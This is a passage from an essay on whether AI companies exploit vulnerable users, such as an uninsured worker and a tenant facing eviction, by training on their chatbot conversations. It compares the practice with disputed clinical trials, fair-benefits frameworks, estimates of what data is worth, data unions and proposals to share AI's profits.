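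But low risk can only reduce how much a person has to understand about an agreement she knows she is making. If somebody takes my pen while I'm looking the other way, I haven't lent it to him, however little it is worth. Those who think a fair opportunity to understand is enough would reply that I could have been watching. They would ask whether the company put the setting where an ordinary user would come across it. Nearly a quarter of Malki and colleagues' participants said they had read a privacy policy, but an earlier British study found that fewer than 1% of people clicked on one. A notice in a document that almost nobody opens gives users a poor opportunity to understand, and a setting that none of ten computing students looked for isn't much better.

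The companies also don't know in advance which conversations are low-risk, but the tenant does. She knows that her landlord would pay to learn about her brother, and that her story would identify her even without her name. She could protect herself in under a minute if she knew she needed to.

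## The view that a valid agreement can still be exploitative

Suppose the tenant knows where the training switch is and understands what training does, but every free chatbot able to draft her defence now answers only people who allow training. She allows it. She is competent and informed, nobody has threatened her, and she is right that the draft leaves her better off. Wertheimer would say that her consent is valid but that the company may still be exploiting her.

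### Gaining from an unfair deal

Some exploitation harms its victims, as slavery does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) distinguishes this from mutually beneficial exploitation, which leaves both parties better off than if they had never dealt with each other. Philosophers have written more about the mutually beneficial kind, because neither harm nor force explains what is wrong with it.

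In a hypothetical case, a woman's car breaks down at night on a remote road, and she would pay up to $1,000 to avoid sleeping in it. The only tow-truck driver nearby spends $100 on a job like this and normally charges $150. Seeing that she has no one else to call, he asks for $900. She knows his usual price and pays.

| | Her gain | His gain |
|---|---|---|
| No tow | $0 | $0 |
| Tow at $150 | $850 | $50 |
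| Tow at $900 | $100 | $800 |

Both of them gain from the $900 tow, but she pays him $750 more than he normally charges because she is stranded.

An unequal division can still be fair. At the normal price the woman gains 17 times as much as the driver, and nobody thinks she is exploiting him. In a 1996 book on exploitation, Wertheimer judges fairness by the price people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side can take advantage of the other's ignorance or special vulnerability. The driver's usual $150 is a rough guide to that price.

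### Three disputed trials

Research ethicists have argued about deals like this since the 1990s, when sponsors from rich countries began running many more trials in poor ones. The best-known dispute concerned AZT, an early HIV drug. A long course, given to a pregnant woman and then to her baby, cut transmission of the virus by two-thirds. *For the Common Good* (London, 2022) explains why few poor countries could use it. The course cost about $800 for each mother and child, up to 600 times what some African countries spent per person on health. Women also had to start treatment early in pregnancy, receive the drug through a drip during birth and avoid breastfeeding, often in places without safe water for formula. American health agencies and their partners therefore proposed testing a shorter, cheaper course against a placebo in sixteen countries.

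In 1997 the *New England Journal of Medicine* published two attacks on the plan. Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe wanted researchers to compare the short course with the long one, so that no woman in the trials would go untreated. Marcia Angell, an editor of the journal, compared the placebo trials to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who headed the National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, defended the trials as a search for a treatment poor countries could use. They quoted Edward Mbidde, who chaired a Ugandan AIDS research committee and described the work as "Ugandans conducting their study on their people for the good of their people". A critic replied that the Tuskegee researchers had also been studying their own people.

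London thinks Angell's principle rules out too much. If researchers must give everyone the best treatment proved anywhere in the world, they can't compare the short course with the long one either, since almost everybody expected the short course to be less effective. Uganda could then never look for a treatment it could afford. The opposite principle, which requires only that participants get what they would have got without the trial, lets sponsors take advantage of any deprivation they find. London's own standard is the best treatment that the local health system could provide and sustain.

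The women who received a placebo were no worse off than they would have been without a trial, so the complaint has to be that the sponsors used the women's lack of treatment to run a study they couldn't have run at home. That charge is fairly weak here, because the trials were meant to find a treatment that the women's own countries could use. In 1998 the trial in Thailand found that the short course roughly halved transmission.

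The charge of exploitation is stronger when the product is mainly for other people. In the early 1990s, researchers tested Havrix, a hepatitis A vaccine, on about 40,000 Thai children. Critics expected most buyers to be travellers and soldiers from rich countries, and nobody had promised to supply the vaccine to Thailand at a price it could afford. But the children in the control group received a hepatitis B vaccine, which was useful to them, and the trial helped build local research capacity. *The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* (2010) argues that the trial was justified if it was the most prudent way to build the infrastructure Thailand needed for its health priorities, even though the vaccine was of little use there.

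The proposed Surfaxin trial is the hardest case to defend. Very premature babies often lack surfactant, a substance that lets their lungs absorb oxygen, and by 2001 doctors in rich countries were saving them with about half a dozen replacement products. That year an American company, Discovery Laboratories, proposed testing a new one, Surfaxin, in poor Latin American hospitals that had none. The company would modernise the intensive care units, which would benefit every baby in the trial, but about 325 dangerously ill newborns would receive a placebo. It wanted the data for American regulators and had not agreed to supply the drug locally afterwards.

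Robert Temple of the US Food and Drug Administration defended the plan. He said that half the babies would get surfactant and better care, that the other half would get better care, and that all of them would be better off than if the company tested its drug somewhere else. The company later dropped the placebo and tested Surfaxin against existing surfactants at sites that included Latin American hospitals.

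### From reasonable availability to fair benefits

Until the early 2000s, the main safeguard against such deals was reasonable availability, the standard that a product shown to work in a population should be made available to that population afterwards. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), whose guidelines many ethics committees follow, included the standard in its 1993 edition, which called for sponsors to agree before a trial began that local people would get any successful product. The Surfaxin proposal did not meet this standard.

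The standard is intuitively appealing because people who take on the risk of testing a drug should be able to use it. But many trials don't lead to a product. Jamrozik and Selgelid point out that strictly requiring one could rule out early studies of how a disease behaves in the people it affects most, though such studies may be necessary for a later vaccine. A village might also prefer a clean water supply to a drug that few of its people need.

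In 2001 the National Institutes of Health held a workshop in Malawi that led to an alternative, which the participants published in 2002 and 2004. They started from Wertheimer's idea that exploitation is a matter of how much each side gets, and concluded that no particular kind of benefit is essential. Their framework has three principles:

1. **Fair benefits.** A population that hosts research should receive a fair overall share of benefits of whatever kind, including medical care during the trial, jobs, new clinics or access to the product.
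2. **Collaborative partnership.** The community negotiates the package with the researchers and decides for itself whether the benefits are worth the burdens.
3. **Transparency.** An independent body, such as the World Health Organization, publishes past agreements so that communities can see what others received.

Supporters also said that a community's benefits should rise with the burdens it bears, with what others gain from the research and with its own contribution. Under this framework, the Thai trial might be fair because of the hepatitis B vaccine and the training, and even the Surfaxin trial might have been fair if the hospitals had bargained for enough benefits.

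### Communities bidding against one another

London and Zollman (2010), in *Research at the Auction Block*, asked what would happen if poor communities bargained this way. Usually more than one community can host a given trial and the sponsor needs only one, so bargaining works like an auction in which each community lowers its demands until hosting would no longer be worth the cost. The community with the lowest costs wins, and it gets roughly what hosting would have cost the community with the next lowest costs.

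London's book gives figures for a study expected to produce $10 million to divide. If each community's hosting costs fall at random between $100,000 and $1 million, the average results are as follows.

| Communities bidding | Winner receives | Winner's profit after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $700,000 | $300,000 |
| 3 | $550,000 | $225,000 |
| 9 | $280,000 | $90,000 |

If the study were worth $10 billion instead, the payments would be the same and the sponsor would keep the rest. So the community's share doesn't rise with what others gain, though the framework's supporters said it should. It doesn't reliably rise with the community's burdens either, because its profit depends on the gap between its costs and the next community's. Paying some of the hosting expenses could even lower that profit. If researchers paid enough to bring the communities' costs down to between nothing and $100,000,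 the average profit of a winner among three bidders would fall from $225,000 to $25,000.

Publishing past agreements makes this worse, because a community that sees what another received can offer to host the next study for less. In the supplementary material for “Research at the Auction Block”, London and Zollman also try a much stricter rule, under which researchers must choose one community and abandon the study if talks fail. Fairly equal deals then become possible, but they aren't stable, because a cheaper community can always offer the researchers better terms for their next project, and both would gain from the switch.

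The model assumes that sponsors go where costs are lowest, and some don't. But Kingori reports that sociologists have found that competition between countries helps determine where companies place trials. Regulators could block deals that give a community too little, but they would need a standard of fairness independent of the bargaining, and they would sometimes overrule communities that wanted to accept.

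*The Fair Benefits Approach Revisited* largely concedes the argument, although its author gave the talk in Malawi from which the framework developed. It still denies that ethical research requires a guaranteed product. But it accepts that the main question can't be how the parties to one study divide its benefits, as it might be when agreeing a fair price with a plumber, because the purpose of research is to produce useful knowledge.

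### The rules on trials now

The current CIOMS guidelines, from 2016, keep the reasonable availability standard and supplement it with fair benefits. Research in a poor community must respond to the community's health needs or priorities. Sponsors and researchers must make every effort, together with the government and others, to make any successful product and the resulting knowledge available there as soon as possible. They may also have to provide further benefits, such as investment in local health services, if a fair overall division requires it.

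The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, last revised in October 2024, permits research with people in situations of particular vulnerability only if the research responds to their health needs and priorities and they stand to benefit from the results. Researchers should include such people only if they can't do the study with a less vulnerable group or, under an exception added in 2024, if leaving them out would perpetuate or worsen their disadvantage. Before a trial starts, sponsors and researchers must also arrange for participants to keep getting any treatment that proves beneficial and that they still need, unless an ethics committee approves an exception.

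Both documents would count heavily against the original Surfaxin plan. They also restrict placebos where an effective treatment exists, and neither permits exposing a participant to serious harm to get a cleaner result.

In practice, these rules don't cover the worker's conversation, because no ethics committee treats improving a consumer chatbot as a medical trial. If one did, the company would have trouble meeting the condition about less vulnerable people, since it has plenty of conversations from people who have doctors and lawyers. It could argue, though, that leaving out people like the worker would give them a worse chatbot.

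### If making no offer is allowed

Temple's defence of the Surfaxin trial raises a more general puzzle. If the company had run its trial in Ohio, nobody would have accused it of wronging babies in Latin America, although those babies would have gained nothing. It seems strange that helping some of them could be worse than helping none.

Philosophers call the principle behind this thought the non-worseness claim. It holds that dealing with someone can't be morally worse than leaving her alone if you have a right to leave her alone, she consents, you both gain and nobody else suffers. A chatbot company could argue that, since it wouldn't wrong the worker by never offering a free service, it doesn't wrong him by explaining his kidney results and keeping the transcript for training.

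According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most writers on exploitation doubt the claim but disagree about where it goes wrong. One possibility is that leaving someone alone is worse than it looks. Many people think the company owes the worker an urgent warning. If so, it never had a right to stay silent and can't treat silence as the baseline.

Another reply is that you may have the right to do nothing, but that right doesn't settle what you may do if you act. The philosopher Joe Horton describes a building about to collapse on two children. You can go in and save one or both, and either way you will lose your arms. Most people think that you may stay outside. But if you do go in, it seems wrong to save only one child when you could save both with no further harm to yourself, even though saving one does more good than staying outside. Likewise, a company may be free not to answer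 the worker, but still be wrong to answer only if it can train on the conversation, when it could answer without training at almost no extra cost. This seems to me the most useful reply for chatbots, because whether the condition is wrong then depends on how much it saves the company.

Malmqvist (2017), in *Better to Exploit than to Neglect?*, argues that exploitation can be worse than neglect when it takes advantage of unjust background conditions, because the exploiter is then also complicit in the injustice. If the worker is uninsured because of an unjust health system, a company that profits from his having no doctor is involved in that injustice in a way that a company ignoring him is not. But it is hard to decide who counts as complicit, since free clinics also depend on people lacking insurance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a builder who charges the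 normal price to rebuild a house after an arson attack, and so profits from an injustice without exploiting the owner. Complicity is easier to see when someone gets terms that only the injustice makes available, as the Surfaxin company would have done by giving babies a placebo.

In *Exploitation's Grounding Problem*, Benjamin Ferguson argues against the common view that exploitation is wrong because it is unfair. If he is right, showing that a deal divides the gains unfairly isn't enough to show that the company has wronged anybody.

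Even if a deal is wrong, outsiders may not be justified in stopping it. Wertheimer favoured a strong presumption that people in bad circumstances should be free to accept unfair deals that improve their lives, provided they consent and nobody else suffers. Faraci (2019), in *Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim*, also defends the view that a job can be wrongfully exploitative even though third parties shouldn't prevent it. If a regulator banned free chatbots that require users to allow training on their conversations, the tenant might get no draft at all, which would be worse for her than getting one on unfair terms.

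However, banning unfair terms doesn't always end the deal. If the tow-truck driver may charge no more than $150, he will probably still come, because he would make $50. The Surfaxin company went ahead with its trial after dropping the placebo group. A ban hurts the people it is meant to protect only if the other side would rather walk away than offer better terms. Companies often say they would walk away, and regulators find it hard to tell when this is true.

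London objects that Wertheimer's presumption permits more than he intended. If a person's gain can outweigh the wrong of exploiting him, it could equally outweigh the wrong of not asking him. Asking takes time and money, and people who refuse, sometimes because they don't understand the offer, lose the benefit. By this reasoning, the company could explain the worker's blood results and train on the conversation in secret, since he would still be better off than with no answer. Wertheimer could reply that asking is how we find out whether someone thinks a deal is good for him. That is a fair reply about a risky trial, where people differ, but it is less convincing about the worker, because almost anyone in his place would want the answer. It also doesn't explain why training on his words in secret would wrong him.

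### Who gains from the worker's conversation

Under the terms in force in December 2026, the worker gets an explanation he might otherwise have paid a doctor for and a warning that could protect his kidneys. The company pays for a small amount of computing. It gains a possible subscriber and, because the training setting is on, one more conversation to train on.

The worker could have had the same answer without the training, so the answer and the training aren't parts of one deal. If they were, he would gain far more from it than the company does. The non-worseness claim protects only arrangements from which both sides gain, and it hardly covers the training, which gives him only a share in whatever it does for later models. Likewise, the tow-truck driver couldn't take a spare wheel from the woman's boot and defend himself by pointing out that she got home.

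The value of his conversation to the company is also hard to determine. A single conversation adds almost nothing to a model that learns from millions of others, so the company would bid close to zero for it in a competitive market. Conversations are valuable only in bulk. Similarly, the auction gives a host community the same amount whether the study is worth millions or billions. A user has even less bargaining power than a village that can host a trial, because the company wouldn't notice if he refused.

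Under Wertheimer's market test, any one user's terms are therefore probably fair or nearly so. Companies also compete for users, which is a large part of why the answers are free. But competition protects people only on terms they can see, and most users don't compare training settings before asking about their health.

Critics may have a stronger case against the whole arrangement than against any single agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes exploitation in a single transaction from structural exploitation, where the rules unfairly benefit one group at another's expense. OpenAI does not train on clinics' workspaces by default, so people without a doctor may supply medical conversations that help improve a product clinics then use for their own patients. This resembles the Belmont commission's example of the poor ward patients.

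The resemblance is only partial. The worker bears a small risk of exposure, whereas the ward patients bore physical risks. He can also use the later models himself as long as the company keeps a good free version, so something like reasonable availability holds. If the company moved its best medical answers to a paid plan, his position would be closer to that of the people in the Surfaxin proposal, who would have helped test a drug that others would buy.

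### Keeping the transcript

Whether the company wrongs an uninsured user by keeping his conversation for training depends partly on how it got permission. If he knew he could refuse and still get the answer, and left training on because he didn't mind, then his need gave him no reason to agree, and it's hard to see any exploitation.

If the user didn't know he could opt out, the company may be taking advantage of his ignorance, which Wertheimer's hypothetical market excludes along with desperation. Ferguson has proposed that exploitation also requires the exploiter to believe, or to be negligent in not believing, that his gains wrong the other person. A company with access to its own opt-out figures, and to surveys in which most users had never heard of the setting, can't easily claim that it had no idea. But the user may not have consented at all, in which case this isn't valid consent to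 unfair terms.

The tenant's case, where every usable free chatbot requires users to allow training on their conversations, tests whether a valid agreement can be exploitative. She is like the woman on the remote road, except that she gives up a transcript instead of money. If the company needs conversations like hers to keep the service running, requiring them is like charging $150, because the condition covers what it takes to provide the service. If it could let people refuse and lose only a small share of its data, requiring hers is closer to charging $900. She agrees because she has nine days to answer an eviction suit, and in this second case the company gets something it could easily do without.

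It matters which parts of her conversation the company keeps, as well as whether it keeps any. A later model could learn a good deal from her question about how to answer an eviction notice without the landlord's texts or the admission about her brother. If the company removed those details before training, it would get most of what it wanted at much less risk to her. If it keeps everything because removing them is a nuisance, she bears a risk to her home to save the company a small expense. Her agreement may be valid, but she would still have good reason to complain about the terms.

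## What a fair return to users would be

A tenant who accepts poor terms because she has nowhere else to go has reason to complain, but it is harder to say what better terms would be. Supporters of fair benefits care about the size of a population's overall share, whatever form it takes, so they would start by asking what users contribute, who bears the risk and what users receive in return.

### What goes in and who bears the risk

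The worker gives the company a record of how a man without a doctor asks about his kidneys, which it can't easily get elsewhere. The tenant gives it a similar record of how someone with no legal training reads a lease.

Most of the risk falls on the user, but some falls on other people. The tenant's brother could lose his home too if the landlord learned about him, and he never agreed to anything. Paying the tenant would do little for her brother, but a return that went to tenants generally might reach him.

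A village that hosts a trial has leaders who can bargain for it, even if they do it badly. Uninsured workers have no such leaders and mostly don't know one another, and the company can't identify them as a group unless it asks about their insurance. That counts against any return that depends on negotiating with them or identifying them.

### What one user's data is worth

Estimates of the value of a person's data differ enormously because they measure different things. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates the cost of paying people to write a model's training text from scratch. It assumes that writers type 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. Even so, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training run for each of the 64 models studied.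 If the tenant types 1,000 words over her nine days, the same method values them at about $2.14.

Hiring people to talk to an AI costs more. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), researchers paid participants 25 cents a minute, plus small bonuses, to talk with voice assistants. At that rate, two hours of the tenant's time would come to $30. But the participants otherwise had no reason to talk to the assistants, whereas the tenant would have written her messages without pay.

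Revenue gives another estimate. Arena runs a website where people chat with AI models and vote on the answers, and it earns money by evaluating models for the companies that make them. In *$100M in eight months*, Angelopoulos thanks Arena's users for their conversations and votes, and reports revenue of $100 million a year and more than 10 million visitors a month, or about $10 a year per monthly visitor.

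That calculation attributes all the revenue to the visitors, ignoring what the staff and computers contribute. It also uses one month's visitors for the whole year, when more people probably visit at some point, so $10 is a high estimate of the average. The revenue may not last, since The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that it depends on how much customers use the service. A chatbot company's gain from ordinary conversations could be higher or lower, and outsiders can't calculate it.

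A fair return could also depend on what the data is worth to the user. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) had 1,999 American users choose between invented subscription plans that differed in price and in how the company handled conversations. Their choices implied that they would pay $2.97 a month to keep their conversations out of training, or $4.35 for highly sensitive tasks, and $11.20 to keep human reviewers from reading them. Nobody spent real money, and the worker might offer little only because he has little money.

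People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to protect it. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants asked 5.47 times as much to let their information become public as they would pay to prevent it. If that ratio held for training, Zou's $2.97 a month would become about $16.

| Question | Rough answer for one user |
|---|---|
| What would it cost to have someone write the tenant's 1,000 words? | $2, once |
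| What would it cost to hire someone to chat for two hours? | $30, once |
| What does Arena earn per monthly visitor? | $10 a year |
| What would users pay to stay out of training? | $36 a year |
| What might they ask for allowing it? | $195 a year |

The last two rows differ because they start from different assumptions about who holds the right to use the conversation. What the tenant would pay to keep it out assumes the company holds that right, while what she would accept to allow its use assumes she does. The dispute about consent assumes that she has a right to waive, so the larger amount, what she would accept, is the more appropriate measure of what she gives up, even though it is the least reliable.

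### Why one conversation adds little and the pool adds much

Suppose a company wants to teach its chatbot how often people with a bad kidney test result don't mention their painkillers unless asked. If half of them don't, an estimate from *n* conversations will typically be off by 50/√*n* percentage points. The typical error is 5 points with 100 conversations and half a point with 10,000.

Adding 9,900 conversations therefore removes 4.5 points of error. But once the company has 10,000, one more removes only about 0.000025 of a point. If the company paid each of the 9,900 people for an improvement of that size, it would pay for only 5.5% of their combined improvement. A language model learns far more than one proportion, but another conversation still adds little when it largely resembles those the model has already seen. Someone writing in a language with few speakers online adds much more.

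Other people's data also lowers the price of the tenant's. If her neighbours have already described how their landlord handles lodgers, the company learns less from her account, and she protects less by withholding it. Economists call this a data externality, which *The Economics of Social Data* (2020) defines as the effect that other consumers' decisions to share have on one consumer. According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Daron Acemoglu and colleagues showed in 2022 that such externalities can lower the price of information and lead platforms to collect more than is good for society. So a low price for the tenant's conversation is weak evidence that conversations like hers are worth little.

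### Data as labour

Some economists think users should bargain together, as workers do. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, object to treating data as free because this ignores users' part in creating it and distributes the gains unequally. They blame dominant "data monopsonists", buyers with enough power to set the price, and argue that competition, regulation and a data labour movement could counter them. Eric Posner and Glen Weyl have proposed data unions. *Data Leverage* (2020) describes how people could withhold or redirect their data to make a company change its practices.

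A tenants' association could organize a data strike now by telling its members to turn training off until the chatbot company promised, say, to remove landlords' messages from its training data. Members would lose nothing by doing this on ChatGPT or Claude, but if every chatbot required users to allow training, strikers would have to go without the help. Recruiting enough people for the company to notice would be harder.

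Many people find the labour comparison strained. The worker asks about his kidneys for his own sake, nobody directs him, and he doesn't depend on his messages for a living. Defenders can reply that, as a user, he resembles an employee in his weak bargaining position rather than in toil. That seems right, but it is a better argument for unions and regulation than for wages.

Individual payment also has practical problems. Using ten datasets, Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*, simulated paying people according to an estimate of how much worse a model would do without their data. Some of the resulting payments were more unequal than American incomes, and in many cases one demographic group's median payment was less than 80% of another's. These were simple classification models, not chatbots, but the results are a reason not to assume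 that payment by contribution would favour the poor. Vincent and colleagues point out that a common pool avoids the need to value each record.

To pay the tenant, a company would also have to keep her name linked to her conversation, and removing that link is one of the main ways to protect her. A payment of perhaps $10 a year isn't worth that loss of protection.

Money paid for data usually doesn't reach the people who made it, either. In *The Economics of AI Training Data*, Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025) documented training data deals between 2020 and 2025 and found that most paid the original creators nothing.

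### Free answers as the return

The companies would most naturally reply that the worker has already received his return. An explanation of a dangerous blood test result is worth far more to him than $10 and probably more than $195. Students in India who got a year or more of a paid plan free received an even larger return.

But the worker's answer didn't depend on training, so it wasn't payment for his data. The researchers who built WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations, did offer a real exchange, giving free use of ChatGPT to people who expressly agreed to let them collect their chats. OpenAI has a similar arrangement with some businesses that build on its models. Under its *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, eligible organisations can get up to a million free tokens a day on its larger models and ten million on smaller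 ones, but only for traffic they share. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.)

Companies can also volunteer their coding sessions for training, as Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* explains. Anthropic offered a discount for this until July 2025, but the current terms mention no payment. So firms have sometimes received a discount for agreeing to what consumers allow by default.

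If the worker's free answer were conditional in the same way, it would be a genuine return, but every objection to requiring consent in exchange for help would apply again. Supporters of fair benefits can avoid this problem because they count what a whole population receives, whether or not each person contributed. By that measure, free answers are a large benefit to people in scarcity. But the company can withdraw them at any time, and it has other reasons to provide them, such as winning subscribers.

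### Whether later models serve the people who contributed

Better answers for people like the worker would be a more fitting return, if they came. There is evidence that such people needed them. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35%, no better than a control group using whatever they normally would at home. The people using the models often left out important details or misread the answers.

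Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT found in 2024 that leading models tended to answer less accurately when a short biography described the user as less educated or less fluent in English. Companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the gaps may have narrowed. The studies still suggest where conversations like the worker's could help most. If a chatbot fails because people without medical training describe their problems badly, it needs to learn from real descriptions by such people.

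Training on users' conversations won't necessarily improve the advice they get. A tenant facing eviction may give the model's draft a thumbs-up because it sounds confident, and the company rarely learns whether she kept her home. Training on her rating teaches the model what reassures tenants, which may not be what wins in housing court. To turn her conversation into better advice, the company needs housing lawyers to check the answers, and it could pay them with part of what it gains from the data. It could also publish how its models do on questions from uninsured patients and unrepresented tenants, so that outsiders could see whether the advice had improved.

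Languages with few speakers online offer the clearest case. The chatbot may serve those speakers poorly until some of them supply data, and they are then the main people to gain. *AfriVoices-KE* (2026), a project collecting speech in Kenyan languages, also paid contributors about $16 for each hour of recording that passed its checks, at rates set above Kenya's minimum wage. Payment works here because people record on purpose and each hour adds a lot.

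### Precedents from plants, viruses and languages

Governments and communities have faced a similar problem with plants and viruses. Under the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty, a company that wants to study a country's plants or microbes generally needs permission if the country requires it, and must agree on how to share the benefits, which may be money, training or joint research. This works tolerably well for a plant from a known place, but badly for genetic sequences that companies download from databases, because one product may draw on thousands of sequences from dozens of countries.

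In 2025 the parties to the underlying biodiversity convention opened the Cali Fund to deal with that. Large companies in industries that use such sequences should pay in 1% of profits or 0.1% of revenue, and at least half of the money should support Indigenous peoples and local communities. The payments don't depend on tracing a sequence to its source. A chatbot company that earned $20 billion a year would pay $20 million at the revenue rate. That is about seven cents for each of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, but the total would pay for many housing lawyers. But companies can decline to pay.

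The San people of southern Africa have tried both profit-sharing and rules of conduct. In 2003 they secured a share of future royalties from hoodia, a plant that San hunters chewed to suppress hunger and that a South African research council had patented. The big companies that had hoped to sell hoodia gave up, and the San received little. In 2017 San leaders published a code of research ethics, partly in response to a 2010 study that sequenced the genomes of four San men. The men had agreed to take part, but San leaders objected that nobody had asked the community and that the publication contained private information about it. The code requires researchers to go through the community as well as the individual, to be honest and to share benefits. The tenant's situation is similar in one way, because her brother also has something at stake in what she agrees to.

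Indonesia got results by withholding virus samples. Around the start of 2007 it stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to the World Health Organization, after learning that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain that Indonesians might be unable to afford. Critics said this endangered everyone, since laboratories need samples to track a virus. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a framework under which manufacturers help pay for the flu laboratory network, and vaccine makers that receive samples promise in advance to donate part of their output in a pandemic or sell it at affordable prices. Unlike Indonesia, free chatbot users have neither a government to bargain for them nor sole control of the material a company needs.

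Some communities keep control of their data through licences. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech in ten days in 2018 and used the recordings to build speech recognition. Its licence treats Te Hiku as the data's guardian and allows uses that benefit Māori. The Nwulite Obodo licence, which lawyers at the University of Pretoria drew up for African language data, gives users in developing countries freer terms than users elsewhere, who have to offer something back. Both licences depend on a community organisation holding the data before any company does, whereas a chatbot company has the conversation as soon as the worker presses send.

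### Shares in AI's wider gains

Proposals to share AI's profits with everyone have multiplied since 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a tax of perhaps 3% on the revenue from using AI models. Most would pay people as citizens rather than as contributors of data.

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half the stock of the largest American AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. An independent commission would vote the shares, so it could in principle press a company to stop training on medical conversations by default.

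In April, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund. The Decoder reports that it would give every citizen a stake and invest in AI companies and the broader economy, and that OpenAI warned that the gains might concentrate in a few firms like itself. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered a report that the company had discussed giving the American government shares. The British MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

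A thousand dollars a year would help the worker far more than any plausible payment for his data, and it might buy him a doctor's appointment. Sanders justifies the fund by saying that AI rests on the "collective knowledge of humanity", but his dividend would go only to people in America. A woman in Malawi whose conversations helped train the same model would get nothing. The tenant, who risks her home, would get the same dividend as someone who has never opened a chatbot.

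Public ownership could also weaken the public's protection. A government that owns part of a chatbot company profits when the company collects more data, so it has a conflict of interest if it also decides what data the company may collect. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to become profitable.

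### Affordable access after training

A company that trains on medical and legal conversations could promise to keep good medical and legal answers free, or nearly free, for a fixed number of years, which would be the closest counterpart to supplying a drug after a trial. It might also promise free users any improvement in those answers within six months of paying customers getting it.

This return suits people facing scarcity better than cash because it gives them what they lack. Training on conversations always feeds into some later model, whereas a clinical trial may produce nothing to share. The company also wouldn't have to know who contributed what.

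One drawback is that answering hundreds of millions of people costs money, and a small company might not survive a promise that a large one could easily keep. A company could also provide a worse model and claim it was good, so somebody outside would have to test the answers. OpenAI narrowed its promise about training on health conversations within months of making it, which suggests that such a promise should be a contract or licence condition that users can enforce, rather than a blog post.

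If the promise covered everyone, nobody would have to allow training to get the help. The worker would benefit even if he had turned training off, though some people will think that unfair to those who left it on. The tenant's brother would be covered as well.

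## The view that consent is the wrong safeguard

A promise of free medical answers would protect the worker whether or not he agreed to anything. Some writers think the rules on training with conversations shouldn't depend on his agreement either, but they disagree widely about what those rules should be. If people who benefit from shared knowledge have a duty to add to it, the company has less need to ask him. If some conversations are too sensitive to use, the company shouldn't train on them even if he agrees. And if training mostly affects other people, he shouldn't be the only one to decide.

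### A duty to contribute

Nearly everyone has benefited from medical research in which other people took part. John Harris (2005), in *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, argued that it is unfair to accept these benefits and refuse to help when the burden is small. He also appealed to the duty to prevent serious harm to others when one easily can. In his view, the duty to help with research covers low-risk contributions, such as giving samples to a biobank, as long as there are safeguards against misuse. He thought compulsion might sometimes be justified, and pointed out that people already accept compulsory jury service.

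In *The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research*, Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer (2009) argue that people should take part in research unless they have a good reason not to, whereas the usual view is that people need a good reason to take part. Their argument rests on the idea that medical knowledge is a public good, which people can use whether or not they helped to produce it. The argument concerns how a person should answer a request, so it doesn't allow researchers to stop asking.

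An opt-out default closely resembles this norm. The company could say that it presumes what a decent user would choose and lets anyone with a reason to refuse opt out. This is probably the best defence of the default, and it fits the worker's case well. His conversation might help the next man with a bad kidney result, and it poses little risk to him once the company has removed his name.

The argument is weaker for a company's model than for medical knowledge. Anyone can use the findings of a published trial, and other manufacturers can copy a drug once its patent expires. A chatbot company keeps the trained model, decides who may use it and at what price, and can withdraw it. The company could make the model available to everyone by releasing its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. That would strengthen the tenant's duty to contribute, but it would also increase her risk,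 because anyone could then probe the model for passages it had memorised.

If there is such a duty, clinics and law firms that use chatbots have it too, since earlier users' conversations may have improved the answers they get. Yet the companies exempt them by default. A clinic can fairly reply that it has no right to give away its patients' secrets, but the tenant could say the same about her brother's secrets.

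Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, argue that patients have an obligation to contribute to a health system that constantly studies its own routine care in order to improve it. They tie this duty to a relationship in which the system also has obligations to patients, including giving each one the best care, sparing them unnecessary burdens and reducing health inequalities. The worker is asking a chatbot because no such system has taken him on. A company could move closer to that relationship by having clinicians check its medical answers and committing to keep them free.

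Even if the worker has a duty to contribute conversations, it doesn't follow that the company may take them. A rich man may have a duty to give to charity, but the charity can't take the money from his wallet. Governments can compel jury service because legislatures have voted for it and courts can excuse people. A court would excuse a juror whose brother was on trial, and the tenant has a similar reason to refuse.

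### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

The use of conversations from people with few alternatives became a scandal before ChatGPT existed. Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit launched in 2013, lets people in distress text trained volunteers for free. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, its chief executive, Trujillo (2025), writes that optional surveys suggest two-thirds of texters have no access to professional mental health support.

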